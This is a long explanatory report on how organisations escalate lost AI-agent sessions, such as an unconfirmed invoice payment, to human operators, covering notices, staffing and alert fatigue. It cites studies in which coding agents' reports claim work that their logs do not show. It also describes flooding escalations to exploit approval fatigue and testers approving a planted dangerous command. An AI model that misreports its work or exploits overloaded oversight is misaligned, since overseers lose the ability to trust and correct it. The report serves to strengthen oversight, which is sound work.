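The freeze is the safer choice for payments, since a two-hour delay rarely matters. But freezing an object that many agents share, such as a stock list, could stop a whole department's work. A company that follows AEP in that case can give each state of the object a version number and attach that number to the notice. If the object has changed by the time the person replies, the component rejects the approval and sends an updated summary.

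The drafts also describe the default action differently. AEP bases it on the escalation's urgency and cites HEM for this, but the cited section requires the default to be chosen in advance and doesn't mention urgency. A designer could satisfy both drafts by choosing a default for each level of urgency in advance.

### Chains that cross organisations

If a vendor runs the invoice company's agent, the escalation chain needs people from both organisations to resolve a lost session. The vendor's staff can stop the process and read its logs, but they can't ask the bank about the company's account. The company's staff can, but they may not have access to the process.

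Sato leaves escalation between organisations as an open problem. In the candidate solution, one organisation's governing component would send a signed message to the other's, which would then continue the chain. The message alone wouldn't settle who tracks the time limits or whose decision counts.

If the vendor goes through its own 61-minute chain before the company's starts, the company hears nothing for an hour, and the last person's time to respond runs out after about two hours. A better contract would require notice to both on-call operators at the start, so that one can stop the agent while the other calls the bank.

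If one organisation hands a case over to another, it should keep its own chain running until a named person on the other side acknowledges the case. A reply from the other organisation's server shows only that the message arrived. If the acknowledgement gets lost, both sides may work on the same case. That does no harm if they only look things up, but it could produce two payments if both retry the payment, so the contract should give only one of them the authority to pay again.

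Protecting contact details is a smaller problem. HEM treats them as confidential and hides the chain from the agent. Instead of giving the vendor a list of employees' private phone numbers, the company could provide a single on-call number that routes calls to whoever is on duty.

### Deliberate flooding

Someone who can trigger escalations at will can use them to cause harm. In HEM, each escalation freezes an object, so an attacker could block the company's invoices without breaking into the payment system. A flood of trivial notices can also hide an important one.

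Suppose 40 false notices arrive at once and each takes five minutes to check. If everyone works only within their own time limit, the on-call operator checks three, the head of payments three and the finance director six. The other 28 reach the default action unchecked. If that action is suspension, the attacker has caused a delay. If the system instead approves whatever the on-call operator hasn't checked within 15 minutes, 37 actions could go through. This is a strong reason not to allow automatic approval for anything an attacker would want approved.

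Sato requires a limit on how often any one session can ask for help and recommends watching for agents that ask unusually often. A limit per session doesn't stop an attacker who can open many sessions, so the company also needs a limit for each customer, credential or source. HEM allows only one open escalation per object, but this doesn't limit the number of messages. Each time the component adds a new condition to an open escalation, it sends the updated notice again and may extend the wait. An attacker who can repeatedly push a monitored value over its threshold could keep the person busy and the object frozen.

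Version 05's safeguard against careless approvals could make flooding worse. If a person's answers suggest fatigue, for example if they approve three requests in under ten seconds each and their overall readiness score is low, the component stops accepting their approvals for 30 minutes by default. An attacker could trigger this block by sending easy requests just before a real one arrives. The person could still terminate a session, and the block doesn't pass to the next person unless the designer has chosen that. But the time limits keep running, so someone with 15 minutes to answer would lose their turn. Sato lists exploitation of approval fatigue among the draft's security concerns.

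The invoice company can reduce the damage by combining notices that share a likely cause into one page that lists the affected sessions. Grouping must not hide differences in urgency. If 39 of the 40 sessions only read documents and one had just sent a payment instruction, that one should get a separate page.

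## Writing the notice and settling the session

The person who answers a page may never have heard of the session and have only minutes to decide what to do. What the notice contains affects how well they decide.

### What the notice should contain

An operator needs to know what the agent was meant to do, the last action that another system confirmed, and any action whose result is unknown. The notice should also list the permissions still active, the results of automatic checks, the consequences of waiting, the available choices and the deadline.

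Suppose the session paying a 900-euro invoice loses contact at 16:58. The invoice is due today, and the bank accepts and cancels payments until 18:00. The monitor stops the agent, queries the bank twice without getting an answer, and pages the on-call operator at 17:10:

> **Payment outcome unknown: invoice 2318, 900 euros. Do not pay again yet. Bank cut-off 18:00.**
>
> - **Task:** Pay invoice 2318 from Marsh Printing, due today.
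> - **Last confirmed action:** The agent matched the invoice to its purchase order at 16:52 (accounts system).
> - **Result unknown:** The agent sent payment instruction 4471 at 16:58 (network gateway log). The bank has not replied.
> - **Access:** The monitor ended the process and suspended its bank credential at 17:01. The agent's read-only credential for the accounts system works until 19:00.
> - **Automatic checks:** Bank status queries at 17:02 and 17:07 timed out. No other session can pay this invoice.
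> - **Cost of waiting:** If the bank never got the instruction, the payment will be late, which will cost about 300 euros. Paying twice could cost 900 euros.
> - **Choices:** (1) Phone the bank about 4471. (2) If it has no record, ask it to block 4471, then pay under a new reference. (3) Leave the invoice locked and call the head of payments.
> - **Deadline:** Acknowledge by 17:20. Settle by 18:00.
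> - **Agent's own report, unverified (16:57):** "Invoice checks out, paying now."

A notice that reads only "Session timed out" could refer to this invoice or to a session that was tidying a folder. The operator would have to look up the session, find the payment reference and discover the 18:00 cut-off before phoning the bank. If that took 20 minutes, it would use 40% of the time left. The operator may also read "timed out" as a reason to retry the payment. The sample notice puts the warning against paying again in its first line, which may be all that a locked phone displays.

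HEM has its own format for requests to a person. Sato requires each request to include the reason for the escalation, the invoice's current state, an identifier for the agent's authorisation and the actions available after approval. The format has no required field for the last confirmed action or for actions with unknown results, though a designer could put both in an optional field. Version 05 also forbids delivery services from shortening or summarising a request, so the company would have to send the full request with a short heading of its own instead of letting its paging software cut the text to fit a phone.

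### Why the facts should come from logs

In the sample notice, each statement about what the agent did names the system that recorded it. Only the last line comes from the agent, and the notice labels it as unverified.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with automatic logs of their actions, using a public collection of 5,851 developer sessions. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the logged actions. Many of the omissions are unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. But a reader can't tell from the report which actions were left out.

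In the study, the further an agent's actions departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log (rank correlation 0.55). The comparison used only the order of six broad types of action, so it shows a tendency and doesn't prove that any particular statement was false. A lost session usually has no final report, and the agent's latest text may be a plan. Agents in the study abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps, so a message such as "Paying now" is weak evidence that the agent sent a payment.

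The researchers also checked 99 claims by hand and found no supporting action in the log for 63 of them. In one, an agent reported that it had pushed its changes to a shared server, but the log contained no push. They chose the sample to cover different kinds of claim, so 63 in 99 isn't a general error rate.

This check tested a language model that judged claims automatically. The model did badly, accepting 37 claims that the human coder rejected and rejecting only seven that the coder accepted. A company that uses a model to write its notices should therefore fill in "last confirmed action" by matching a log entry exactly, not by asking the model whether the log supports the agent's account. Asking a supervising agent isn't a safe substitute either. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that its Opus 5 model can pass on claims from subordinate agents without verifying them.

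Even a correct log entry may not show that the task is complete. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done". The push had succeeded, but it went to a different branch from the one the user's request was about. Similarly, a bank's confirmation that money left the account doesn't show that the agent had the right account number for the supplier.

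The agent's account is still worth including because it may contain a lead, such as a remark that the supplier has changed its bank details. The agent's confidence score, which HEM includes, is better left out because it has no bearing on what the bank did.

### People who take over work they weren't following

People tend to do worse when they take over from an automated system after losing track of what it was doing. In a 1995 experiment on a navigation task, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris found that people decided more slowly after an expert system failed, and that this delay was associated with a poorer understanding of the situation.

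A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output without checking other evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in 1999 with a simulated flight task. Participants with a very reliable but imperfect aid missed events that it didn't flag and followed its wrong advice when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

There is now some experimental evidence on AI agents too. Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Sidekick*, had 30 people solve arithmetic problems while an agent copied scores into a spreadsheet. The researchers instructed the agent to enter two wrong scores in each column of 16, and participants lost points for wrong entries. Each person tried three displays:

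| Display | Average errors in the spreadsheet | Average total score |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | 2.51 | 148 |
| Chat window and a small panel of text | 2.32 | 139 |
| Sidekick, which added colour warnings, screenshots and a narrated replay of the agent's actions | 1.31 | 163 |

People working without the agent scored about 115, so even imperfect help was useful. Sidekick roughly halved the errors compared with the chat window, and the time people spent monitoring the agent did not differ significantly. One participant said the text panel's unchanging colour "made it seem everything was fine".

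The participants were 22.6 years old on average and had practised the task beforehand. An operator paged about an unfamiliar session knows much less. The study also can't show which of Sidekick's features helped. In pilot tests, smaller penalties led participants to overlook errors, so the results may depend on the size of the penalties.

A better display can also make people more confident without making them much more accurate. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich summarise three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which an interface designed to help people find agents' errors had this effect. A company that tests its notices should therefore measure whether operators reach the right answer, not whether they like the format.

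*When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026) also reports that four participants left the agent alone because they had their own work to do and found correcting it burdensome. There is less research on urgent handovers. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) examined what remote operators of an autonomous vessel need between an alert and taking control, but its sample of five is too small to estimate how often people make the wrong choice.

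None of these studies involved a lost session, but they suggest two precautions. The notice should give the result of each check instead of a conclusion, because an operator who reads "probably paid" may not check any further. The form for closing the case should have a field for the bank's confirmation number instead of a tick box marked "paid", because the number is harder to supply without checking.

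### Settling the invoice step by step

The operator acknowledges the page at 17:12. She first has to make sure the agent can't do anything more. She checks with the credential service that the suspension took effect, and looks for work the agent had handed to other programs. Jarmak warns that a review can record a rejection while the rejected action remains possible. Likewise, if nobody checks that an order to stop the agent worked, the agent may still be able to act.

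At 17:16 she phones the bank. The next step depends on its answer:

| Bank's answer about instruction 4471 | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| It has made the payment, or will make it this evening | Does not pay again, and marks the invoice as paid once the bank's ledger shows the payment |
| It refused the payment | Corrects the cause, such as a wrong account number, and pays under a new reference |
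| It has no record | Asks the bank to block 4471 in case the instruction arrives late, then pays under a new reference |
| It can't tell before 18:00 | Keeps the invoice locked, sets a time for the next enquiry and warns the supplier |

If the bank has no record of the first instruction but can't block its reference, paying again risks a duplicate payment. Given the costs in the notice, paying again is the better choice only if the chance that the first instruction will still go through is below one in four. The head of payments decides whether to take that risk.

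Completing the work means doing only the steps that remain. If the operator gives them to a new agent session, that agent also has to find out what its predecessor did. *Handoff Debt* (2026) tests this with coding agents that take over from other agents at 181 points in a set of tasks. At 61 of those points the task was already solved, so the successor needed to preserve the work rather than redo it. The researchers selected the tasks, so this share doesn't show how often that happens in practice. They described the predecessor's notes to the successor as historical evidence and told it to inspect the code before relying on them. A new invoice session should get the same warning, along with the bank's answer.

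To reverse the work, the operator cancels the payment or asks for a refund. She should ask for a refund only once she has evidence that the payment went through. She can abandon the work if nobody needs it any more, for instance because the supplier has withdrawn the invoice. Even then she has to find out whether the bank paid, because the company would want its money back if it did.

She also has to tell the people affected. The clerk who started the session should hear early, or he may see an unpaid invoice and pay it by hand. If the payment may be late, she should tell the supplier that the company sent an instruction, the bank hasn't confirmed it, and someone will call again tomorrow morning. She shouldn't say the company has paid, because that would be a guess.

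Finally, she records the outcome, the evidence for it, what she did and who made each decision. For a confirmed payment, the evidence is the bank's confirmation number and the time of the call. Jarmak proposes a similar record for software checks, with each result tied to the exact version checked and every repeated attempt included. Likewise, the bank's answer about 4471 is evidence only about the payment with that reference. She also records the two queries that timed out, because many such failures would suggest a fault in the connection to the bank.

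### HEM's six decisions

HEM gives the person six possible decisions. Version 04 mostly refers to five but defines six, and Sato corrected the number in version 05 without changing the definitions.

| Decision | What it does in HEM | What it would do for the lost invoice session |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Lets the requested action go ahead if the access policy permits it | Could send the payment a second time |
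| Approve with constraints | Does the same under extra conditions, which can have a time limit | Could cap the amount, but would not reveal whether the bank had already paid |
| Redirect | Refuses the requested action and authorises a different one | Could have the agent query the bank, if it is still running |
| Terminate | Closes the session and revokes its authorisation | Would stop the agent but leave the payment unsettled |
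| Defer | Gives the person more time | Would help while the bank looks for the payment |
| Approve with payment | Adds to the session's budget for resources such as computing | Would not apply, because it is valid only when a session is running out of resources |

Staff in an accounts department could mistake "Approve with payment" for approval to pay the supplier's invoice, but it pays for more computing. The time limit on an approval with constraints could also surprise people, because it restricts only when an action may start. A payment that begins at 17:59 under a limit of 18:00 can still go through after 18:00.

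These decisions let the operator say whether the agent may continue, which suits a request for approval. After a lost payment, the more urgent question is what has already happened, and none of the decisions lets the operator answer "the bank paid at 17:30" or "nobody knows".

A designer could work around part of this. HEM requires each type of object to have a defined treatment when its session ends, so the company could mark unconfirmed invoices "in doubt" at termination. Each decision can also include a written rationale with a reference number, such as the bank's. But the rationale explains why the person made the decision, and a program looking for unpaid invoices would have to interpret it.

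Terminating a session requires a written rationale that states a safety reason, but the component checks only that the text is there. An operator closing a session that crashed while reading documents may have no safety reason to give, so operators would probably learn to paste in a stock phrase. The invoice company should add a separate outcome field with four values (done, not done, partly done and unknown) and require evidence for the first three.

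### Closing a session whose outcome is still unknown

The company can close the session once the agent has stopped and has no working credentials, but it should keep the invoice open until there is evidence about the payment. The bank statement will normally provide that evidence within days.

Some outcomes never become clear. An agent may have sent a complaint through another company's web form, for example, which gives no receipt, and that company may not answer enquiries. The operator's organisation can reasonably close such a case as unknown if it meets these conditions:

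- Every person and system likely to know the outcome has answered, or has failed to answer by a set date.
- Nothing the agent started can still take effect.
- The largest plausible loss is below a limit that the organisation set in advance.
- Anyone outside who might suffer from the mistake knows about it.

Cost can also justify stopping the search. If there is a 50% chance that the company paid a 15-euro subscription twice, the expected loss is 7.50 euros, which is less than the 10 euros it costs to ask.

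Only the person who controls the money and can order further enquiries should accept the risk. At the invoice company, that is the head of payments up to a set amount and the finance director for larger amounts. This follows Jarmak's principle of assigning responsibility only where control exists, and it rules out the on-call operator and the clerk who started the session. The company also can't accept a loss on its supplier's behalf, so it has to tell the supplier, who can check its own account.

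The record should name the person who accepted the risk and state the amount and the reason. It should label the case "closed, outcome unknown" rather than "failed", because a clerk who later reads "failed" may assume that the bank never paid and send the money again.

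## Estimating the workload and staffing for it

A company can estimate how much operator time its lost sessions will take each day by multiplying four numbers:

operator time = sessions per day × share with an unknown outcome × share of those that automatic checks can't settle × minutes per case

Of the invoice company's 2,000 daily sessions, 60 (3%) end in an unknown state. Automatic checks settle 42 of these, leaving 18 for operators. Assuming each takes 20 minutes to handle, operators need 6 hours a day for the 18, compared with 20 hours if they handled all 60.

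The result depends heavily on the assumed 3%. If sessions stopped silently at the 38% rate seen in the AppWorld runs that Advani set aside, and checks were equally effective, the company would need 76 operator-hours a day. Those agents used older models, so the company should count its own lost sessions instead. A week's 14,000 sessions would be enough to estimate a true rate of 3% to within about 0.3 percentage points, if sessions failed independently. One bank outage in that week would distort the estimate, so the company should count outages separately.

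The average minutes per case can also understate the time operators need for the cases left to them, because automatic checks tend to settle the easy ones. Suppose the 60 cases average 20 minutes, but the 42 that the checks settle would have taken a person 14 minutes each. The other 18 then average 34 minutes and take 10.2 hours a day, which exceeds one operator's eight-hour shift. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of teams that use AI, finds that AI relieves an overloaded team only if it reduces the average demand for human attention below what the team can supply. That demand includes rework when errors come back to the same people. For the invoice company, rework includes the harmful cases that its checks wrongly clear.

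### Why six hours of work can need more than one person

Six hours of work fits into an eight-hour shift if the cases arrive evenly spaced. Real cases arrive at random, so three may come in ten minutes and none in the next two hours. The operator can't use idle hours to work on cases that haven't arrived yet.

Queueing theory describes this with three quantities. The arrival rate, λ, is the average number of cases that arrive per hour. The service rate, μ, is the number one operator can finish per hour when busy. Utilisation, ρ, is the share of time that operators are busy, which is λ/μ for one operator. In the simplest model, cases arrive independently at a constant average rate and handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which most cases are short and a few are very long. With one operator, the average wait before work on a case begins is then

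*W* = ρ / (μ − λ)

If 18 cases arrive over an eight-hour day, λ is 2.25 an hour. At 20 minutes a case, μ is 3 an hour, so ρ is 75% and the average wait is 0.75/0.75, or one hour. The wait grows quickly as the operator's spare time shrinks. The average is 20 minutes at 12 cases a day, but 3 hours 40 minutes at 22. At 24 cases the operator has no spare time, and the model's average wait is infinite.

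With two operators sharing one queue, each is busy 37.5% of the time. About 20% of new cases arrive when both are busy, and the average wait falls to about three minutes.

An hour's wait matters only in some cases. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, compares the expected wait with how long someone has to undo the action. If the wait is longer, it treats the escalation as too slow by design. The company must then add operators, escalate fewer cases, block that type of action or deny it by default. For a lost payment, denial may come too late.

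The page about invoice 2318 reached the operator at 17:10, 50 minutes before the bank's cut-off. If settling it takes 20 minutes, the operator has to start within 30 minutes. An average wait of an hour is too long, but many cases can start late even when the average is short. The table assumes that 4 of the 18 daily cases are pages and the other 14 are queued notices.

| Arrangement | Average wait, pages | Average wait, queued notices | Pages that wait over 30 minutes |
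|---|---|---|---|
| One operator, cases in order of arrival | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 52% |
| One operator, pages go to the front | 18 minutes | 72 minutes | 21% |
| One operator, pages interrupt other work | 4 minutes | 76 minutes | 5% |
| Two operators, cases in order of arrival | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 3% |

Letting pages interrupt other work helps the urgent cases almost as much as hiring a second operator. A second operator mainly speeds up the queued notices, most of which can wait an hour. The model slightly overstates the benefit of interruption because it assumes that the operator can return to a half-finished case without losing time.

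Two operators still wouldn't settle every urgent case by 18:00. About 11% would take more than 50 minutes from arrival to completion, mostly because they take long to handle. Adding staff wouldn't shorten the handling time, but a better notice might.

Uneven handling times also make other cases wait longer. If 16 of the 18 cases take 10 minutes and two take 100, the average handling time is still 20 minutes and one operator is busy 75% of the time, but the average wait rises from 60 to 90 minutes. If every case took exactly 20 minutes, the average wait would be 30 minutes. *Queue & AI* finds that AI can reduce an overloaded team's average load to a manageable level and still leave longer waits than a method with less variable handling times.

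A busy operator may also work more slowly. If each case took 25 minutes instead of 20, the operator would be busy 94% of the time and the average wait would exceed six hours. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), another queueing model, assumes constant human performance and acknowledges this as a limitation, since people may become slower or less accurate as a backlog grows. They may also pay less attention to each case, which is why *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues from modelling that escalating more actions can make oversight less safe.

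### Nights, absences and skills

The calculation so far puts all 18 cases in office hours. But the company's sessions run around the clock, so about 12 of the 18 would arrive outside an eight-hour shift. If nine of these were queued notices, the operator would start each morning with three hours of work waiting. The other three would be pages, and someone would have to answer them at night.

Covering nights takes many more people than the hours of work alone would require. Google's *Being On-Call*, a chapter of its guidance on running reliable online services, says a team at one site needs at least eight engineers to cover every hour of the week, assuming two are on call at a time in week-long shifts and nobody is on call more than a quarter of the time. With two sites, it recommends at least six people at each. If the sites are in distant time zones, nobody has to work nights. The invoice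 company has only six hours of cases a day, so it would probably do better to share a rota with another team or buy night cover from a supplier.

Whoever provides the cover needs to understand payments. Srikumar and Nguyen write that reviewing a flagged agent failure takes knowledge of the field as well as skill at sorting alerts. Their example is a bank reviewer who must distinguish a defensible decision about a client from a discriminatory one. A night operator borrowed from the IT department can stop an agent, but may not know whether to ask the bank to block a payment reference. An accounts clerk trained to handle lost sessions could be the second operator during the day and do other work when the queue is short.

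### When an outage produces 200 cases

The company starts about 83 sessions an hour. If each sends one payment and the bank stops replying for 2 hours 24 minutes, 200 payments are in doubt, and nobody can find out whether they went through until the bank is back.

Handling 200 cases one at a time, at 20 minutes each, takes about 67 operator-hours, or more than eight working days for someone who does nothing else. In practice it would take much longer because new cases keep arriving. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), a simulation of teams of developers and agents, updates its escalation queue by adding new cases to the old backlog and subtracting those that people resolved. One operator at the invoice company can resolve 24 cases a day and receives 18, so the backlog of 200 would shrink by only six a day and take about 33 working days to clear.

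The cases share a cause, so the operator can do much of the work once. She asks the bank for a list of every instruction it received during the outage, which might take an hour, and then checks each payment against the list at about two minutes each. The total is 7 hours 40 minutes instead of 67 hours. If a program matches 190 of the payments by exact reference and she investigates the other ten at 20 minutes each, the total falls to about 4 hours 20 minutes.

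She still has to check each payment, because the outage may not have affected them all in the same way. The bank may have received 120 of the instructions and lost the other 80. If the company sent all 200 again, it would make 120 duplicate payments of 900 euros each, which would cost it up to 108,000 euros. A session may also have failed for an unrelated reason during the outage, so any payment that doesn't match the list needs its own case.

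Grouping also helps operators meet deadlines. Suppose the bank recovers at 16:00 and 15 of the 200 invoices are due that day. An operator who handles invoices one at a time can settle about six by 18:00. If she gets the list first and then checks the 15 urgent payments, she finishes at about 17:30.

The queue model doesn't account for outages, because it assumes that cases arrive independently. If 18 cases a day did arrive independently, a day with 40 or more would happen about once in 500 years. The model also describes long-run averages, but the company has to handle an outage on the day it happens. And it assumes that more operators mean faster service, but a second operator can do nothing about these payments while the bank is down. The company should therefore use the queue model for ordinary days and plan for outages separately, by listing the services its agents depend on and estimating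 how many sessions would be lost if each one failed.

A better response is to keep the burst small. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for an Australian government department, examines saturated human oversight among other concerns. A company can guard against this by setting a maximum load for each operator and slowing or pausing its agents when the load exceeds that limit. If the monitor stops agents from sending payments ten minutes into the outage, about 14 payments are in doubt instead of 200. The other sessions are only paused and can continue when the bank is back online.

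The monitor needs to recognise a burst early, and five new cases in ten minutes is a reasonable trigger for grouping cases and pausing payments. At the ordinary rate, that would happen by chance less than once a year, but this outage would produce five cases in under four minutes.

### Alarm limits in control rooms

Chemical plants and refineries have decades of experience with operators who receive too many alarms. The two best-known standards are EEMUA 191, from an association of industrial equipment users, and ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) says both standards set a target of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes in normal operation, and count more than two as poor. The target is based on the roughly ten minutes an operator needs to assess an alarm, act on it and see the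 plant respond. During upsets, the ISA-18.2 target is at most ten alarms in any ten minutes.

EEMUA published the upset limit in 1999, and experimental support for it came later. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) describes a study that used video recordings of operators in a training simulator to estimate that responding to an alarm takes about 49 seconds. Earlier research suggested that people shouldn't be busy for more than 80% of the available time, so operators need about a minute for each alarm.

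Reising and Montgomery also collected data from 37 operator consoles. About a third met the target for normal operation, and the median was 1.77 alarms per ten minutes. Only two came close to the upset limit, and 24 had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100 alarms. The plants mostly supplied data from their better consoles, so the industry as a whole probably did worse.

Later experiments suggest that operators can handle somewhat more. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes two studies with a pipeline simulator. Students responded equally fast to up to 10 alarms in ten minutes, but more slowly to 20. Professional operators began to fall behind at 30, when each alarm took them almost 26 seconds and a new one arrived every 20 seconds. The researchers call the industry limits conservative, but their participants had no other work to do. *Empirically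 evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (2015) recommends no more than one alarm a minute.

These limits don't apply to lost sessions, because a payment case takes far longer to handle than an alarm. One case every ten minutes would be 48 cases in an eight-hour day, which at 20 minutes each is 16 hours of work. Hollifield raises the same objection for the chemical industry in *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates*. An operator can restart several stopped pumps in ten minutes but may manage only a few alarms an hour about an overfull tank, because many combinations of flows could be the cause.

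Keeping alarms near a limit does not show that operators are coping. Hollifield, a consultant who sits on the ISA's alarm committee, says one operator can manage at most about 300 alarms a day. According to HPOG's *Alarm handling*, operators at an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998 had been receiving 300 to 400 alarms a day and routinely ignoring them.

Hollifield also shows how an average can hide a burst of alarms. In his example, a plant averaged 0.96 alarms per ten minutes over a week, just inside the target. But 252 of the alarms came in two floods that lasted a total of 70 minutes, and the operators probably missed about 180. An outage that puts 200 payments in doubt once a month would add fewer than seven cases a day to the invoice company's average.

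### Google's limit for on-call shifts

Google's limit is much lower, at two incidents per 12-hour shift. This is based on Google's experience that an incident takes six hours on average, including finding the cause, repairing the damage, writing a review and fixing the underlying faults. Google's *On-Call*, a later chapter, illustrates the limit with an invented team that regularly gets five incidents a shift. The team's engineers have time only to contain each problem, so the causes remain and produce more pages.

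Google counts all alerts with the same root cause as one incident, so the 200 payments would count once. If the invoice company's four pages a day have separate causes and arrive at the same average rate day and night, they average two incidents per 12-hour shift. With random arrivals, about a third of shifts would have three or more, which exceeds Google's limit of two. Google also expects a typical shift to have no incidents, which for random arrivals means an average below 0.7 per shift, or about 1.4 a day.

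Settling the payments in one of the company's cases takes 20 minutes rather than six hours, so an operator could settle many more than two. But the 20 minutes don't include finding out why the session was lost. If a recurring fault causes six of the 18 daily cases and takes an engineer 120 hours to fix, the repair saves two operator-hours a day and makes up for the engineer's time in 60 working days.

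## Keeping operators responsive when many sessions are flagged

An operator can miss a harmful session even when the notice reaches her on time. She may have too little time to read it, or she may have learned from earlier false alarms that such notices rarely matter. She may also open and close it out of habit, without checking anything.

These causes affect operators' responses differently and need different remedies. Operators who are short of time leave notices unopened, and adding a second operator helps. Operators who distrust notices respond slowly, or not at all, to the kinds that usually prove harmless, and a new operator will soon learn to do the same. Operators who respond out of habit answer quickly and nearly always give the same answer. Most research on alert fatigue can't separate the three causes because it records only whether someone acted on an alert.

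### Hospital alarms and clinical reminders

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to tell some of these causes apart in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They studied three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. In that time, the clinicians' software showed them about 1.27 million reminders about care such as overdue vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

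Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept each reminder for every additional reminder per visit (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%). Acceptance fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of visits a clinician handled in a year made no detectable difference. The researchers also followed six newly introduced reminders to see whether clinicians grew numb to them. Only one, a flu-vaccine reminder, showed an early peak and then a decline, and patients seen late in the season had probably had the vaccine elsewhere.

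For the invoice company, the study suggests tracking how many notices arrive together and how many repeat earlier information. It is weaker evidence that time pressure doesn't matter, because a yearly count of visits doesn't show whether a clinician was rushed on a given afternoon. The study was observational, and nobody reviewed the overrides to see which were mistakes and which were clinicians correctly ignoring pointless reminders.

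Other studies that Ancker and colleagues cite found mixed results. In one, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, which looks like numbness. An influential review found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. In a randomised trial of public health messages, recipients' odds of remembering the content fell by 41% with each extra message per week.

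Evidence on hospital alarms is plentiful but less exact. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, counted 48 studies that examined alerting, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. Some staff ignored or switched off alarms that could have signalled a patient's decline. These counts don't show how large the effects were. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a UK study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance than those who received fewer than ten, but the nurses rated themselves.

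Self-ratings of alert fatigue can miss distrust. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some participants said that poor alerts caused them no fatigue because they had stopped relying on those alerts. If an invoice company asked its operators whether they felt tired of notices, those who no longer read them might say no.

### False alarms and learned distrust

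Laboratory experiments isolate distrust better, because researchers control how often an alarm is true. In 1995 James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton gave participants alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, which psychologists call probability matching. For example, they answered roughly a quarter of all alarms when a quarter were true.

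Matching would be expensive for the invoice company. After automatic checks and grading, about one queued notice in 14 is about a harmful session, so an operator who investigated only one in 14 would miss 93% of the harmful ones. The average loss per notice is about 64 euros (900 divided by 14) and an enquiry costs 10 euros, so every notice is worth checking.

The effect doesn't always appear in real work. In 2009 Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined about 500 collision warnings at five US air traffic control centres. Nearly half were false, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers at centres with more false warnings ignored true ones or reacted later. Controllers can watch the aircraft on their own screens, and they often acted before the warning came. An operator dealing with a lost session can't see its state unless the notice shows it.

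Security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's computers for attacks, have far lower precision. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from one centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of these, or roughly two to 13 a day, were true attacks. Another 49% correctly matched the activity that the rule described, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. Reading even 24,000 alerts at one minute each would take 400 hours, so analysts at such a centre have reason to distrust alerts and to rush through them.

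*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) traces the problem to base rates. Suppose ten of 100,000 events are attacks, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but flags 1% of harmless events. It raises about 1,010 alerts, of which about ten are real. So an accurate detector can have 1% precision if what it detects is rare.

These figures measure how many alerts analysts receive, not how many attacks they miss through fatigue. Srikumar and Nguyen write that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout, but give no source. Surveys by companies that sell alert-sorting software are weak evidence on this point, because respondents rate their own fatigue and the companies benefit from a high number.

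### What approval rates show

For AI agents, the most quoted evidence is how often users approve an agent's requests for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because most requests may be harmless. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A perfect reviewer rejects exactly those 30 and approves 97%. A reviewer who rejects 30 at random also approves 97%, but catches only about one harmful request. To tell the two apart, someone has to know which requests were harmful.

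OpenAI's figures support the same point with an AI reviewer, which can't get bored. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a system that reviews requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to act outside its restricted environment. The system approved 99.1% of requests in a sample from the company's own use. The sample seems to have consisted of requests that users had already approved, which would raise the rate. The system refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions.

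Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, and takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely. That may be true, but users can also reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds about what they want.

Anthropic's experiment with a planted command is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them it was about permissions. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

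The fall from 17% to 5% fits habitual approval, but about 83% of testers approved the command even after few earlier requests, so repetition within a session can't be the main cause. These testers may not have understood the command, or may have felt no need to protect a test environment that wasn't theirs. The testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and used the result to justify replacing manual approval as the default.

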